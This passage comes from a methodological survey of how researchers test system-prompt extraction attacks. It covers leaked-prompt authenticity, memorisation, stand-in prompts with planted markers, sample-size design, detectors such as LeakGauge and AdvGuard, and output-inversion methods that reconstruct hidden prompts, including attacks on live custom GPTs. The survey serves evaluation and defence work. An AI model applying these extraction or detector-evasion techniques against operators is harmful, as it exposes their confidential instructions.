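A leaked prompt can be useful in a test even if it isn't genuine. Once testers install it as a system prompt, they know the target text and can score extraction attempts against it exactly. Its origin matters when they claim that the result applies to the product it supposedly came from, or that the prompt is typical of production prompts. An invented prompt could bias the result in either direction. It would probably be tidier than a real one, and so perhaps easier to extract, but nobody seems to have measured this.

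People often doubt whether particular leaked prompts are authentic. When a supposed GPT-5 prompt circulated in August 2025, Hacker News users questioned whether anyone could reproduce it and raised the possibility that it was a decoy, according to TechBriefly's *gpt 5 system prompt leak reveals new rules* (2025).

The best available check on a leaked Claude prompt is to compare it with the text Anthropic publishes. Patsakis and colleagues measured the share of the published prompt's five-word sequences that appear verbatim in the leaked file. The share was a reassuring 76% to 94% for four models but only 38% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they do not explain. The comparison cannot check the tool text, which Anthropic does not publish and which is the main reason a tester would want the leak. A high match is also limited evidence that the rest of the file is authentic, because a forger would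 surely start by copying the official prompt.

For other companies, the usual check is to compare a prompt with a second copy. In *AISPA*, an audit of prompts from 88 products, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked the maintainers of their source collections how they gathered the texts, and measured the overlap between copies of the same product's prompt in different collections. Comparing copies is sensible where two exist, but 341 of the 407 files that Patsakis and colleagues studied have no duplicate in another collection.

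One maintainer of a leak collection has suggested that doubters ask the model whether parts of the text are correct, ask it about parts that are not in the text, see whether the whole makes sense, search the web for matching extractions, and regenerate the reply to see whether it changes. The maintainer adds that writing so many fakes would be pointless. system_prompts_leaks' *Frequently Asked Questions*, a documentation site for the largest collection, also relies on matching extractions, and treats the companies' silence about accuracy as a sign that the texts are real.

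Some of these checks are circular, because a model that invented a prompt may also confirm it, especially when the tester has just shown it the text. Coherence proves little in a language model's output. Web matches may be copies of one original leak, or may come from people who sent the same query to the same model. Asking about a passage that isn't in the text is a better check, because it reveals a model that agrees with everything. Regenerating the text also helps, because a text invented on the spot should vary between attempts. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, accepted an extracted prompt for ChatGPT's study mode because several attempts agreed. But agreement can't distinguish a system prompt from a text that the model has memorised.

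### Recall that passes for extraction

In late 2025, a user asked Claude Opus 4.5 for its system message and received, among other things, a section titled "soul_overview". Ten regenerations produced the same text except for one missing parenthesis. The user suspected that the document came from the model's training rather than its prompt. According to Willison, Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the company had trained Claude on a real document of this kind. The text was authentic and stable even though it wasn't in the system prompt.

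Models can also recall other companies' prompts. *System Prompt Open*, a gallery of texts that Zheng and colleagues' method extracted from 45 commercial models and agents, notes that some models misidentified themselves. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5, for example, sometimes began its output with the known opening of GPT-4's prompt.

A model may already have been trained on the stand-in prompt used to test it. If it reproduces the prompt partly from training, the attack gets credit for an extraction that would fail on a secret prompt. The three small collections have been public for years, and about 68,000 GitHub users have bookmarked the largest leak collection, so current models have probably been trained on much of this material. No one appears to have measured how much this inflates extraction scores.

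Research on other tests suggests the problem could be serious. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that some models, given a few solved examples from a published test, reproduced further questions word for word, with correct answers, that were not in the input. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base did this on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The paper's remedy is to count every such question as wrong, which gives a deliberately low estimate of the model's ability.

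Something similar would work for prompts. The tester runs the no-prompt control, and if the model still produces the stand-in, the extraction counts as failed. Changing a few details before installing the text would also help. If the installed prompt has a refund limit of £55 and the model reports the £40 of the public version, it was reciting from memory. A prompt that appeared after the model's training data ended also avoids the problem, as long as it isn't a light revision of an older one.

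### Outdated versions

Operators change system prompts without renaming the product. In April 2025, OpenAI revised ChatGPT's system prompt overnight because the model had begun to flatter its users. Willison (2025) could compare the two versions only because someone had extracted both. A tester using a copy saved the day before would have had a stand-in that still contained the faulty instruction. On 19 November 2025, Anthropic added a passage about rude users to the prompts of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, which were already in service (Willison, 2025).

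If a tester scores an attack on a live product against an old copy of its prompt, the score will be too low, because even a perfect extraction of the current prompt will differ from the copy. If the tester uses the old copy to practise the attack, the direction of the error is harder to predict. The attack may work on the copy because of an exception the operator has since removed, or fail because of a rule that no longer exists. But old prompts tend to be shorter, which probably makes them easier to extract. Lin and colleagues found that average length rose from about 9,000 characters for products of 2024 to more than 30,000 in 2025.

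Patsakis and colleagues measured changes between prompt versions by counting the words inserted and removed in each update. Anthropic's published prompts changed by an average of 1,319 words per release for the Sonnet models and 1,424 for Opus, while the average in a series of leaked Claude prompts was 15,049. The researchers take the difference as a warning that the leak record is unstable, because successive files may come from different settings or capture different amounts of the text. That is plausible, but the published series omits most of the tool definitions, which may change more often than the rest of the prompt. In the largest step, 10,262 of the 16,946 added words concerned tools. Outsiders cannot tell the two explanations apart without dated official copies of the full prompts.

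A tester should at least record the date of the stand-in and the exact version of the collection, as Patsakis and colleagues did. For Claude, a better check is to compare the stand-in with *system-prompts* (Willison, 2026), a dated history of Anthropic's published texts that shows, for example, which lines differ between Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

### Only the prompts that leaked

A leak collection contains only prompts that somebody managed to extract. It leaves out products that resisted extraction, so an attack that does well on the collection may do worse on products in general.

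The size of this effect depends on how many prompts resist extraction. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) cites a 2025 study that found 92.2% of 14,904 custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT that users configure with their own instructions) vulnerable to extraction. If that rate held everywhere, testing only on leaked prompts could raise a success rate by at most 7.8 percentage points, because only that share would be missing. But custom GPTs run on one platform, and many of their makers are amateurs. If only half the prompts in a better-defended group leaked, the error could reach 50 points.

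Whether a prompt leaks also depends on how hard its owner tries to protect it. Willison's *Leaked system prompts from Vercel v0* includes a statement by Vercel's technology chief that the company at first protected the prompt of its app-building assistant, v0, with processing before and after the model, but later gave this up. Other companies try harder. In *Grok 4 Heavy Protects it's System prompt*, a forum discussion opened by irthomasthomas in July 2025, one participant reported that the product blocked even an encoded request and guessed that a second model was screening inputs and outputs. Another pointed out that trying to extract the prompt would first require a $300 monthly subscription. High prices and obscurity, like defences, keep prompts out of the collections. Of the 407 files, 210 come from Anthropic or OpenAI, and probably nobody has tried to extract a kitchenware shop's prompt.

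Collections of leaked prompts leave out prompts that resisted extraction. Part of this bias disappears when a tester installs a leaked prompt in another system. If a product resisted because of a filter outside the model, its prompt's wording might have been no harder to extract than any other. The bias remains if the wording itself caused the resistance, because the collection is then missing the prompts that would have defeated the attack.

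Selection also makes it harder to judge defences. Patsakis and colleagues find that 35 of the 62 companies' prompts include at least one defence against injection or disclosure, usually just an instruction to keep the prompt secret. They advise against relying on such instructions because these prompts leaked anyway. This may well be good advice, but it doesn't follow from the leaks alone, since they don't show how many prompts with the same instruction stayed secret.

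The remedy is to choose the products first, attack all of them, and report both successes and failures. This is expensive and needs permission, and the apparent successes still need checking if the operators don't help.

### Missing tools, filters and retrieved text

Even a genuine, current prompt is only one part of a product. Leaked files may lack tool definitions, and no system prompt contains the filters around the model or the documents that the application retrieves during a conversation. According to the documentation for system_prompts_leaks, its files may omit safety filters and server-side processing, and long prompts may be cut off.

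Most of the collection's texts come from web and phone apps, but a tester will normally install them through a developer interface (API). According to the documentation, these interfaces have their own base prompts, which customers can neither see nor change. Willison found signs of one in the API for GPT-5. The stand-in may therefore be running underneath instructions that nobody outside the provider has read.

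Extraction looks too easy when the stand-in lacks the real application's filters. Hui and colleagues simulated a filter that deletes any sentence in the reply that exactly matches one in the true prompt. On the 50 Poe applications, the filter cut PLeak's exact recoveries from 68% to 30% and those of the four competing attacks to zero. PLeak still recovered some prompts because its queries had the model alter each sentence slightly.

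For prompt injection, it is less clear whether a stand-in overstates or understates how well an attack would work on the real target. A copy of the shop's assistant with no refund tool gives an attack nothing to misuse, but a copy that has the tool without the shop's refund limit would be too easy to attack.

*Hidden in Memory* (2026), a study of attacks that plant false information in an assistant's long-term memory, rebuilt system prompts for Claude, GPT and Gemini from leaks and compared them with other copies. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the main source was a leaked prompt for a different model, Opus 4.6, checked against a Sonnet 4.6 leak and Anthropic's release notes. To save money, the main Claude tests used a shortened version that kept the memory instructions but dropped tools unrelated to memory. The paper considers this an adequate substitute for its purpose. That is reasonable because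 the attack works through memory, although the removed text could still have changed how the model used its remaining tools. Running a small sample of attacks with both versions would show whether the cuts matter, and would cost much less than using the full prompt throughout.

### Short prompts in place of long ones

Average prompt length in PLeak's test collections ranged from 23 to 190 tokens, and the prompts of the live Poe applications averaged 97. The five leaked Claude prompts averaged more than 20,000 words, at least 200 times as long as the Poe prompts. Even if an attack reliably gets a model to repeat one paragraph, the model might lose its place, summarise or stop early in a text of that size. Short stand-ins are therefore likely to make extraction look easier than it is, at least when the aim is to recover the exact text.

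Li and colleagues ran one existing attack on their prompts at five levels of complexity, from bare personas to commercial texts, some of which come from three leak collections. The three levels in between have 250 to 600 tokens and add output formats, tools, reasoning steps and finally defences. All five similarity measures declined gradually from the simplest level to the most complex. The decline can't be attributed to length alone, because GPT-4o wrote the prompts for the first three levels, the fourth adds deliberate obstacles, and the fifth comes from human-made products.

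PLeak provides a slightly cleaner comparison because it varied the number of worked examples in otherwise similar prompts. Recovery fell as the number rose from one to four. But a longer prompt isn't necessarily safe, since the extraction from Claude Code described earlier came to nearly 7,000 tokens, on a much newer model than PLeak's.

A tester could isolate the effect of prompt length by cutting one production prompt to 100, 500, 1,000 and 4,000 tokens and running the same attack on each version. Reporting success separately for short and long prompts is less work and would still keep readers from mistaking results on short persona prompts for results on long product prompts.

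### Prompts that resemble each other

Public collections contain many near-copies. Patsakis and colleagues found 29 groups of near-duplicates among the 407 files, which leaves 370 distinct documents. Prompts for related products also overlap. Roo Code is a programming assistant derived from Cline, and 54% of the five-word sequences in its prompt also occur in Cline's. If a researcher optimises an attack on one prompt and tests it on the other, success will look like transfer to a new prompt even though about half the text is shared. All versions and relatives of a prompt should therefore go in the same set, either practice or test.

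Prompts can also have similar embeddings while sharing little text. The prompts for Devin and Amp, two coding agents, have almost no five-word sequences in common, but their embedding similarity is 0.915. The similarity expected by chance for coding agents can therefore be very high.

### Why testers still use them

Public prompts have advantages over invented ones. In the merged leak collections, 639 of the 4,725 emphatically worded lines concern tool use and only 56 concern harmful content, whereas a researcher inventing a prompt would probably fill it with refusals. Testing an attack only on polite personas leaves out most of what operators write.

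Published and leaked prompts are also available to everyone, so two groups that test different attacks on the same version of the same file can compare their results, and a third can repeat both experiments years later. Researchers cannot do this on a live product once the operator has changed the prompt. Using these prompts avoids putting anyone's secrets at risk. Hui and colleagues restricted their tests to public prompts partly for that reason, and Patsakis and colleagues carried out no new extractions.

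The collections, however, contain little that fits the kitchenware shop. The nearest category is the narrow or embedded assistant, with 99 files, but some of these are only fragments, such as the voice-mode variant of a general chatbot. A tester could borrow the layout and the style of the tool definitions from these files, but would have to write the order lookup, the refund limit and the rule about other people's orders.

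## Writing synthetic prompts and planting markers

A tester who finds no suitable public prompt has to write one. This takes more work than reusing one, but a model cannot have memorised a prompt written after it was trained. The tester can also change one feature of the prompt at a time to find out what an attack depends on.

### From visible features to sixty prompts

The tester first lists what any customer can see. The shop's assistant gives its name, replies in two or three sentences, looks up an order from its number, refunds some damaged goods and won't discuss other people's orders. Every stand-in should produce this behaviour, since one that doesn't certainly differs from the target. The rest of the target prompt is unknown, so the tester varies it across the stand-ins.

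Suppose the prompts vary in length (750, 1,500, 3,000, 6,000 or 12,000 tokens), in number of tools (two, four or eight), in whether the list of rules is short or long, and in whether they forbid disclosure. One prompt for each combination makes 5 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 60 prompts. The tester pads each prompt to its target length with neutral text, such as delivery times and advice on cleaning pans. Without this filler, prompts with more tools would also be longer, and the tester couldn't tell whether the tools or the length made extraction harder.

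The 150 prompts that Li and colleagues attacked do have this problem. Their five levels are:

| Level | Typical length in tokens | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | role |
| 2 | 250 | role, plus either an output format or tools |
| 3 | 500 | role, output format, tools and steps to follow |
| 4 | 600 | as level 3, plus defences |
| 5 | over 4,000 | up to all of these, in prompts from real products |

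The levels can't show which feature caused the decline in accuracy from level 1 to level 5. The step from level 3 to level 4 comes closest to isolating a single feature, because it adds only about 100 tokens, but even this step combines two defences, reminders to keep the prompt secret and a decoy prompt.

GPT-4o wrote the simpler prompts and was also the model under attack. If it sometimes invented a prompt instead of revealing the real one, the invented prompt would probably have resembled the real one in style and layout, and so scored too high. A tester can reduce this risk by having a different model or a person write the prompts.

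Text that forbids disclosure should be a separate feature because it can change which attack looks best. Li and colleagues tested this with an instruction to ignore requests for the prompt. Without the instruction, their attack, ExtraHerO, scored 49.90 on keyword matching, and RememberTheStart, the best older attack, scored 24.92. With the instruction, the scores were 14.60 and 14.81. ExtraHerO still led on sentence similarity, but that measure can be high for texts that reveal little.

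### Three prompt sets, two opposite rankings

Das and colleagues ran the same attacks on three sets of prompts. Two contain short prompts (254 ChatGPT roles and 1,250 synthetic multilingual prompts), and the third is a collection of about 283,000 longer synthetic system prompts. One attack gives the model step-by-step instructions, another shows it examples of the desired reply, and the third hides the request between harmless questions. The table gives the percentage of prompts extracted by each attack, in that order, from two OpenAI models that are now old:

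| Prompt set | GPT-4 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT roles (short) | 96.9 / 99.2 / 99.2 | 29.5 / 40.9 / 28.7 |
| Multilingual prompts (short) | 86.0 / 89.0 / 98.5 | 67.5 / 55.0 / 44.5 |
| System prompts (longer) | 45.5 / 60.0 / 87.0 | 80.0 / 65.0 / 63.0 |

On GPT-4, the role prompts were the easiest to extract and the longer system prompts the hardest, but on GPT-4.1 the order was reversed for all three attacks. The reversal is unlikely to be due to chance. The percentages for the two larger sets are all multiples of 0.5, which suggests samples of 200 prompts and a margin of error of about seven points, much less than most of the differences. A tester who concluded from GPT-4 that longer prompts are safer would have been wrong about GPT-4.1.

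The effectiveness of defences varied just as much. When Das and colleagues added an instruction not to reveal the prompt, attacks on Falcon-3, a small open model, still succeeded on 78.7% of the role prompts but only 1.4% of the multilingual ones. With the same defence on Llama-3, attacks succeeded on 0% of the role prompts and 7.0% of the multilingual ones. They report identical figures for all three attacks wherever they used this defence. Three separate experiments are unlikely to match to the second decimal place every time, so it is safer to treat each set of three as one measurement.

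### Access codes

A tester can plant a marker in the prompt and search the replies for it, which avoids having to judge how similar two texts are. *Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2023), an online game in which players attacked each other's bank accounts, is an early large-scale example. A player protected an account by writing instructions and choosing an access code. The model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, was supposed to reply "access granted" only to someone who entered the code. Attackers saw neither the instructions nor the code. Many players put the code in their instructions, so an attacker could extract it and log in with it. The game produced 126,808 attacks on 46,457 defences.

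For the extraction test built from this material, the score is the share of replies that don't contain the code, ignoring case, so nobody has to choose a similarity threshold or judge a paraphrase. Toyer and colleagues also measured how often the model granted access when given the correct code, because a model that refuses everything never leaks but is useless. The shop's tester needs a similar check, so that a stand-in that no longer looks up orders doesn't count as a successful defence.

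The test can't show how often an average attack succeeds, because it includes only attacks that were known to work. In each of its 569 pairs of attack and defence, the attack had already extracted the code from at least two of three reference models.

Exact matching also misses some leaks, because a model may paraphrase the code or give enough hints for the attacker to guess it. Toyer and colleagues therefore also counted cases in which the attacker entered the correct code immediately afterwards when they searched the game records for extraction attacks. They then had GPT-4 identify indirect leaks in a separate set of examples. GPT-4 was right in 97% of the cases it flagged, but found only 84% of the leaks.

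### What a leaked code leaves open

A single marker, such as an access code, can make a leak look larger or smaller than it was. Recovering the code proves only that one line of the prompt leaked, and the attacker may have obtained it through a riddle or a poem without learning any of the surrounding rules. A model may also recite all its instructions except the code, because the code is the one thing it was told to protect.

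The tester can plant a marker in each part of the prompt instead. In the shop's stand-in, the markers might be a form number of eight random letters and digits in the tool section, an unusual limit such as £37 in the refund rule, and an invented name for the complaints team in the safety section. A reply that contains the form number and the limit but not the name shows that some text from the tool section and the refund rule leaked. Checking whether either part leaked in full requires the fidelity measures described earlier.

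Random strings and facts fail in different ways. An eight-character form number with 36 options for each character has about 2.8 trillion possible values, so nobody will guess the right one. But a model that summarises its instructions will probably leave the number out, and a simple search will miss it if an attack makes the model spell its reply backwards. The £37 limit stays in a summary but is easier to guess. If the tester picks a whole-pound limit at random from £20 to £99, a blind guess is right one time in 80.

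The tester can measure such accidents by using different markers in each prompt. After attacking one prompt, the tester also searches the replies for the refund limits of the other 59. If they turn up about as often as the correct limit, the model is guessing.

The tester also controls the software around the stand-in, and can search the model's raw output as well as the text shown to the user. If a marker appears only in the raw output, the model output the marked text and the software withheld it. An outsider attacking the real shop could not tell this from a refusal by the model.

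Markers change the prompt. A line that announces a secret code may make the model less likely to reveal its prompt, so it is better to attach markers to ordinary items such as forms and limits. Running some prompts without markers and comparing the fidelity scores would show whether the markers affect the result.

### Keeping prompts and attacks for the final test

Testers try many versions of an attack and keep the best. Its success rate on the prompts they practised on will be too high, because they chose it partly for lucky results on those prompts. Testers should therefore practise on a separate set and save the 60 prompts for the final test, once the attack is final. Anyone testing a defence needs to hold back attacks as well, and two defence studies from 2026 show why.

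*The Model's Tell* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes LeakGauge, which tries to detect an extraction attempt before the model replies. It adds a sentence to the input in which the model announces that it will give its system prompt. It then measures the probability the model assigns to each token of that sentence, and a small classifier turns these probabilities into a risk score. The team used 212 role prompts and 83 attack templates, and kept 30% of each out of training so that they could test four cases: a new prompt, a new attack, both or neither.

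They also tried a version without the added sentence, which used the probabilities of the last 20 tokens of the input. The results for Llama-4-Scout are below, measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen harmless query. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Detector | Neither new | New prompts | New attacks | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
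| LeakGauge | 0.976 | 0.947 | 0.974 | 0.950 |
| Without the added sentence | 0.983 | 0.986 | 0.557 | 0.545 |

Researchers who held out only prompts would have picked the second detector, which is almost useless against attacks it hasn't seen. It had apparently learned the wording of the training attacks.

A classifier can also do worse on new texts than on new attacks. In a related experiment with retrieved documents instead of system prompts, a simpler classifier on Qwen3-235B scored 0.774 when neither the attacks nor the documents were new, 0.654 on new attacks, and 0.512 on new documents. It had trained on encyclopedia and finance texts, and the new documents were emails, medical texts and scientific claims. The 212 system prompts all came from one collection, so a "new" prompt was just another role description. LeakGauge's good results on new prompts are therefore weak evidence of how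 it would do on a 10,000-token prompt full of tools. The shop's tester should hold back whole types of prompt, such as all those with eight tools, as well as individual texts.

The same applies to attacks, since two templates may be variants of one idea. In *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026) therefore held out entire attack families from training. Their system, AdvGuard, first checks each message separately, then links similar messages from the same session and looks for repeated rephrasing of a request. They trained its classifier on three families and tested it on the fourth, rotating through all four. It caught an average of 99.98% of the unfamiliar attacks with no false alarms.

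In another test from the same study, where attacks made up a tenth of the traffic, AdvGuard caught between 91.1% and 100% of them and wrongly flagged up to 3.4% of harmless queries. Unfamiliar attacks are unlikely to be easier to catch than familiar ones, so the held-out test was probably easier in some other way, perhaps because it used equal numbers of attacks and harmless examples.

The choice of attacks mattered even more for the part of AdvGuard that checks single messages. On its own, it caught at least 95% of attacks in one experiment but only 69% in another that used different attacks and longer conversations. An attacker who needs only a few queries will face this part alone, because AdvGuard analyzes linked messages only once there are 30 of them.

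The rotation didn't hold back any system prompts. AdvGuard's classifier doesn't take the prompt as input, so this gap matters less than it would for LeakGauge, but how much text gets past the defence could still depend on the prompt. Nayan and colleagues measured this on public collections of prompts. With AdvGuard running, one automated attack exactly recovered at most 2% of the prompts in each of seven collections. None of these collections consists of long prompts for agents.

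### Who could run these defences

AdvGuard needs access to the operator's gateway to read each incoming message and identify its session. It doesn't need the system prompt, the replies or anything from inside the model, so an operator that rents its model could use it. LeakGauge needs the probabilities of the input tokens, which common serving software provides to whoever runs the model. An operator whose provider returns only text could not use it. An outsider can install either system only on a stand-in for the real shop.

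Both systems detect attempts rather than leaks. When Zhang, Dong and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B answer the attacks, its replies covered on average 53% of the protected text, counting words that appear in the same order. Replies to harmless queries covered 18%, because any two texts share some words. Many of the attacks LeakGauge is meant to flag would therefore have recovered only part of the prompt. To find out how much leaked, the operator would still have to compare the replies with the prompt or search them for markers.

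### How many prompts, and how many attempts

Suppose the tester attacks each of the 60 prompts five times. The 300 results are not independent, because a prompt that leaks once will probably leak again. The within-prompt correlation, ρ, measures the strength of this tendency. It is 0 if attempts on the same prompt are no more alike than attempts on different prompts, and 1 if all attempts on a given prompt have the same result. For example, ρ would be about 0.6 if half the prompts leaked on about 89% of attempts and the other half on about 11%.

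With m attempts per prompt, the design effect shows by how much the repetition reduces the information:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ = 1 + 4 × 0.6 = 3.4

The 300 runs are worth 300 / 3.4, or about 88 independent ones. If half of them succeed, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, and not the six that 300 independent runs would give. Spreading the same number of runs over more prompts helps a great deal:

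| Prompts | Attempts on each | Design effect | Equivalent independent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 6.4 | 47 |
| 60 | 5 | 3.4 | 88 |
| 150 | 2 | 1.6 | 188 |
| 300 | 1 | 1.0 | 300 |

Adding attempts on the same 60 prompts provides little extra information. Twenty attempts on each would be equivalent to about 97 independent runs, and no number of attempts could be equivalent to more than 60 / 0.6 = 100. Repetition is still useful for finding out whether an attacker with five tries would succeed at least once. In that test, each prompt counts as one success or failure, so the sample size is 60.

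The real ρ has to be estimated from a pilot. If the model's settings make its replies nearly deterministic, ρ will be close to 1, and five attempts per prompt will provide little more information than one. If nothing leaks in 300 runs, ρ can't be estimated, and the cautious choice is to use the number of prompts, 60, as the sample size. A common rule of thumb puts the upper limit on the leak rate at three divided by the sample size, here 3 / 60, so up to 5% of such prompts might still leak.

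Comparing types of prompt takes more data than estimating an overall success rate. The group of 30 prompts that forbid disclosure and the group of 30 that don't each provide about as much information as 44 independent runs. When success rates are near 50%, the difference between the two groups has a margin of error of about 21 percentage points, so the experiment could miss a fairly large effect. Comparisons by length are even less precise because each of the five lengths has only 12 prompts.

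Repetition can also make published samples look larger than they are. LeakGauge's hardest test has 1,600 attack examples, which matches the number of ways to pair about 64 prompts (30% of 212) with about 25 templates (30% of 83). Its results on new attacks therefore rest on roughly 25 templates.

Attempts can also affect each other directly. Once AdvGuard's classifier identifies an attack, it blocks the rest of the session, so every later attempt fails. Starting a new session each time avoids this but removes the history that AdvGuard relies on. To test such a defence fairly, the tester should run whole sessions and count each as one attempt.

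### Whether the target resembles the prompts

The margins of error above apply to other prompts written by the same method. They don't cover the shop's real prompt, because the tester chose the 60 prompts for variety rather than drawing them at random from the prompts that shops use. Adding more prompts written the same way would make the estimate more precise, but no more applicable to the shop's real prompt.

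Matching the visible features doesn't solve this. With all 60 stand-ins, the assistant looks up orders and refuses to discuss other people's orders, but everything else varies. The real prompt might contain a returns policy longer than any of the stand-ins, or it might omit the refund limit because the software enforces it. The shop may also use a different model, which can matter a lot, as the reversal between GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 shows.

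If an attack succeeds on all 60 prompts, the tester only needs to assume that the real prompt isn't much more unusual than these. If it instead succeeds on nearly all the prompts without text forbidding disclosure and on almost none of the others, the forecast for the shop depends on whether its prompt contains such text. The tester can report both success rates but can't tell which one applies.

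## Reconstructing a prompt from ordinary outputs

An outsider can learn something about the shop's prompt by using the assistant, because every reply depends on the system prompt θ as well as the customer's message. A cheerful reply about a broken kettle suggests an instruction to sound friendly, and a £60 claim that goes to staff suggests a limit on claim amounts. Researchers call the general problem of finding a prompt from its outputs language model inversion. The attacker never asks for the prompt, so the model has no request to refuse, even if it has been instructed not to disclose the prompt.

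### A model trained to work backwards

*Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* describes output2prompt, a method that uses a second language model to reconstruct a system prompt from a product's answers. The attacker sends the product four harmless requests, each for 16 short items of one kind: sentences in which the assistant describes itself, questions a user might ask it, situations where it would be useful, and comparisons with ChatGPT. The second model takes the 64 items as input and generates a guess at the system prompt, θ′.

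This second model is a version of T5, a small open model with 222 million parameters. Its encoder turns text into lists of numbers, and its decoder generates text from them. An ordinary encoder relates every input token to every other, so with n items of l tokens each, memory use grows with n²l². The team encoded each item yᵢ separately and joined the results end to end (⊕):

h = Enc(y₁) ⊕ Enc(y₂) ⊕ … ⊕ Enc(yₙ)

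Memory use then grows only with nl², at little cost in accuracy, and training took four hours on one graphics processor.

Training requires prompts whose text is known, so the team had GPT-3.5 write them from the names and descriptions of real custom GPTs. They trained on 25,000 of these prompts and tested on 1,000. The guesses had an average cosine similarity of 98.1 out of 100 with the originals on the synthetic test prompts, but on 29 prompts from actual GPTs the similarity fell to 89.9 and BLEU fell from 36.8 to 6.4. The synthetic prompts all came from GPT-3.5, which was told to aim for about 200 tokens and start with the same words, so even unrelated ones probably have similar embeddings, but the paper does not report their average similarity.

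The team also asked GPT-4o whether the true prompt and the guess were likely to produce similar outputs. It answered yes for 99.0% of the synthetic prompts and 65.5% of the real ones. GPT-4o based these answers only on the text of the two prompts, and the team did not run the guesses to compare outputs. The team simulated the apps through an API rather than attacking live products.

The length of the guess depends mostly on the training prompts. The guesses averaged 173 tokens when the true prompts averaged 108, and 204 when the true prompts averaged 433. The cosine similarity hardly changed. Because the team capped guesses at 256 tokens, this model could not reproduce a prompt of several thousand tokens, however informative the answers were.

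### Guessing and checking

Li and Klabjan (2024), in *Reverse Prompt Engineering*, avoid training altogether. They take five replies to the same input and have GPT-3.5 propose five candidate prompts. They run each candidate and compare its reply with the five originals using ROUGE-1, which measures how many single words two texts share. The candidate's score is

sᵢ = ½ · (mean(Sᵢ) + max(Sᵢ))

where Sᵢ contains the five comparisons. If these are 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.70, the mean is 0.44 and the score is 0.57. The maximum counts because a good candidate may produce a reply close to one original and unlike the rest. GPT-3.5 then describes how each candidate's reply differs from the originals and revises the candidate, and the best ones go into the next round. Five rounds take about 230 model calls, but these can run on a rented model. The product itself has to answer only five times.

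When GPT-3.5 guessed a prompt from a single reply, it tended to copy incidental details. For example, one reply listed start-up ideas that happened to involve customer service and cybersecurity, and the guessed prompt specified both. Five replies made it easier to separate what the prompt required from what the model had happened to write.

Li and Klabjan tested three sets of 100 public prompts. One set consisted of role prompts, and the others were mostly user requests such as maths problems. On GPT-3.5, the guesses for the mixed set had a cosine similarity of 90.1 with one embedding model and 71.2 with another. On the role prompts, the method beat output2prompt by 2.3% and 8.1%, even when output2prompt had all 64 outputs. It did worst on prompts that restrict the reply, such as one that allowed only drawings made of text characters. All five replies to that prompt were drawings of the same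 cat, and the reconstruction was a request for that cat. Li and Klabjan did not test a live product either.

In *PRSA*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) also guess prompts and check the outputs, but they do most of this before they see the target. They collected public prompts in 18 categories, such as email, travel and code, with examples of input and output. A model guessed each prompt from its example, the team ran the guess, and the model listed how the new output differed from the original in features such as theme, tone and sentence structure. The most important differences became a checklist for each category. To attack an unknown prompt, they need its category and as little as one example, which the model uses with the checklist to guess the prompt.

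A second step removes details specific to the example from the guessed prompt. If the example was an advertisement for a mobile phone, the guessed prompt will probably mention phones. The method finds words in it that are close in meaning to the nouns in the input, tests which of them it can remove, and replaces those with blanks, so that the prompt would also work for another product, such as a kettle.

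Yang and colleagues score a copied prompt by dividing the similarity between its replies and the original's by the similarity of the original's replies to each other. If the original's replies to one question have an average BLEU of 0.40 with each other, and the copy's replies average 0.30 with them, the copy scores 0.75. The division makes sense because replies vary, so without it even the true prompt would score below 1. The team tested 360 prompts on sale in two online marketplaces. In a closer study of six categories, GPT-4 scored 0.503 on this BLEU-based measure by itself and 0.798 with the full method.

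This is the only study described here that reports attacks on live products. The team chose 50 popular custom GPTs that claimed to have instructions against prompt theft. They could not see the true prompts, so they judged success from the replies. To count as a success, a copy had to score at least 0.6 on BLEU, 0.75 on grammar and 0.9 on overall structure. The team had set these thresholds using marketplace prompts, after experts and ChatGPT labelled each copy as consistent or inconsistent with the original. Results based on the thresholds matched the labels 98.2% of the time.

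By this standard, the version using GPT-4 copied 36% of the apps when given one example and 48% when given three or more. A direct attack on the prompt text succeeded on 8%. These figures come from the 2024 version of the work, which Yang and colleagues presented at USENIX Security in August 2025.

With only 50 apps, the 95% confidence interval for the 36% figure runs from about 24% to 50%. The thresholds, which come from marketplace templates, also may not suit chat applications. A bigger weakness is that each score uses two test inputs by default, so an app could count as copied even if most of its rules were never tested. Yang and colleagues attribute some failures to apps with no clear category, and others to apps that used uploaded files, whose contents a copied prompt would not contain.

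### Asking about one element at a time

*Uncovering Prompt Elements*, a 2025 conference paper by Qian, Peng and colleagues, describes a method called prompt cloning, which uses questions designed to reveal particular elements of a prompt. A language model split 170 public prompts into parts, and the team grouped these by meaning to find recurring elements such as role, tone, goal, steps and constraints. They then wrote harmless questions for each element. For example, a user can compliment a baking assistant on its joyful manner and ask how it was made. The assistant in the paper replied with a list that included humour, a cosy tone and encouragement, although its prompt told it to refuse attempts at "prompt engineering".

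To build the clone, the team splits the replies into sentences, groups those with similar meanings and keeps the longest from each group, although keeping the shortest did very slightly better in their comparison. A model then compares the clone's replies with the original's and suggests edits, which stay only if the similarity rises.

The evaluation used 282 questions that set a definite task but allowed many possible answers, such as explaining why the sky is blue. The team selected questions that produced different replies with and without the system prompt. For each question, they compared three replies from the clone with three from the original and took the median cosine similarity. Across all questions, this median averaged 0.683 for the model with no system prompt, 0.743 for the first clone and 0.762 for the edited clone. The best match among the replies averaged 0.849, which is the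 source of the "up to 85%" similarity in the abstract. The team reports no test on a live product.

The edited clone is a modest improvement over no prompt. Qian and colleagues give the original prompt a score of 1, which means the clone closes about a quarter of the gap between no prompt and the original. The true gap is probably smaller, because the original's replies also differ from each other. If their similarity to each other were 0.85, the clone would close nearly half of it. The paper also doesn't report holding any questions back from the editing stage, so part of the clone's advantage may come from being edited to fit the test questions.

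### Different prompts, same answers

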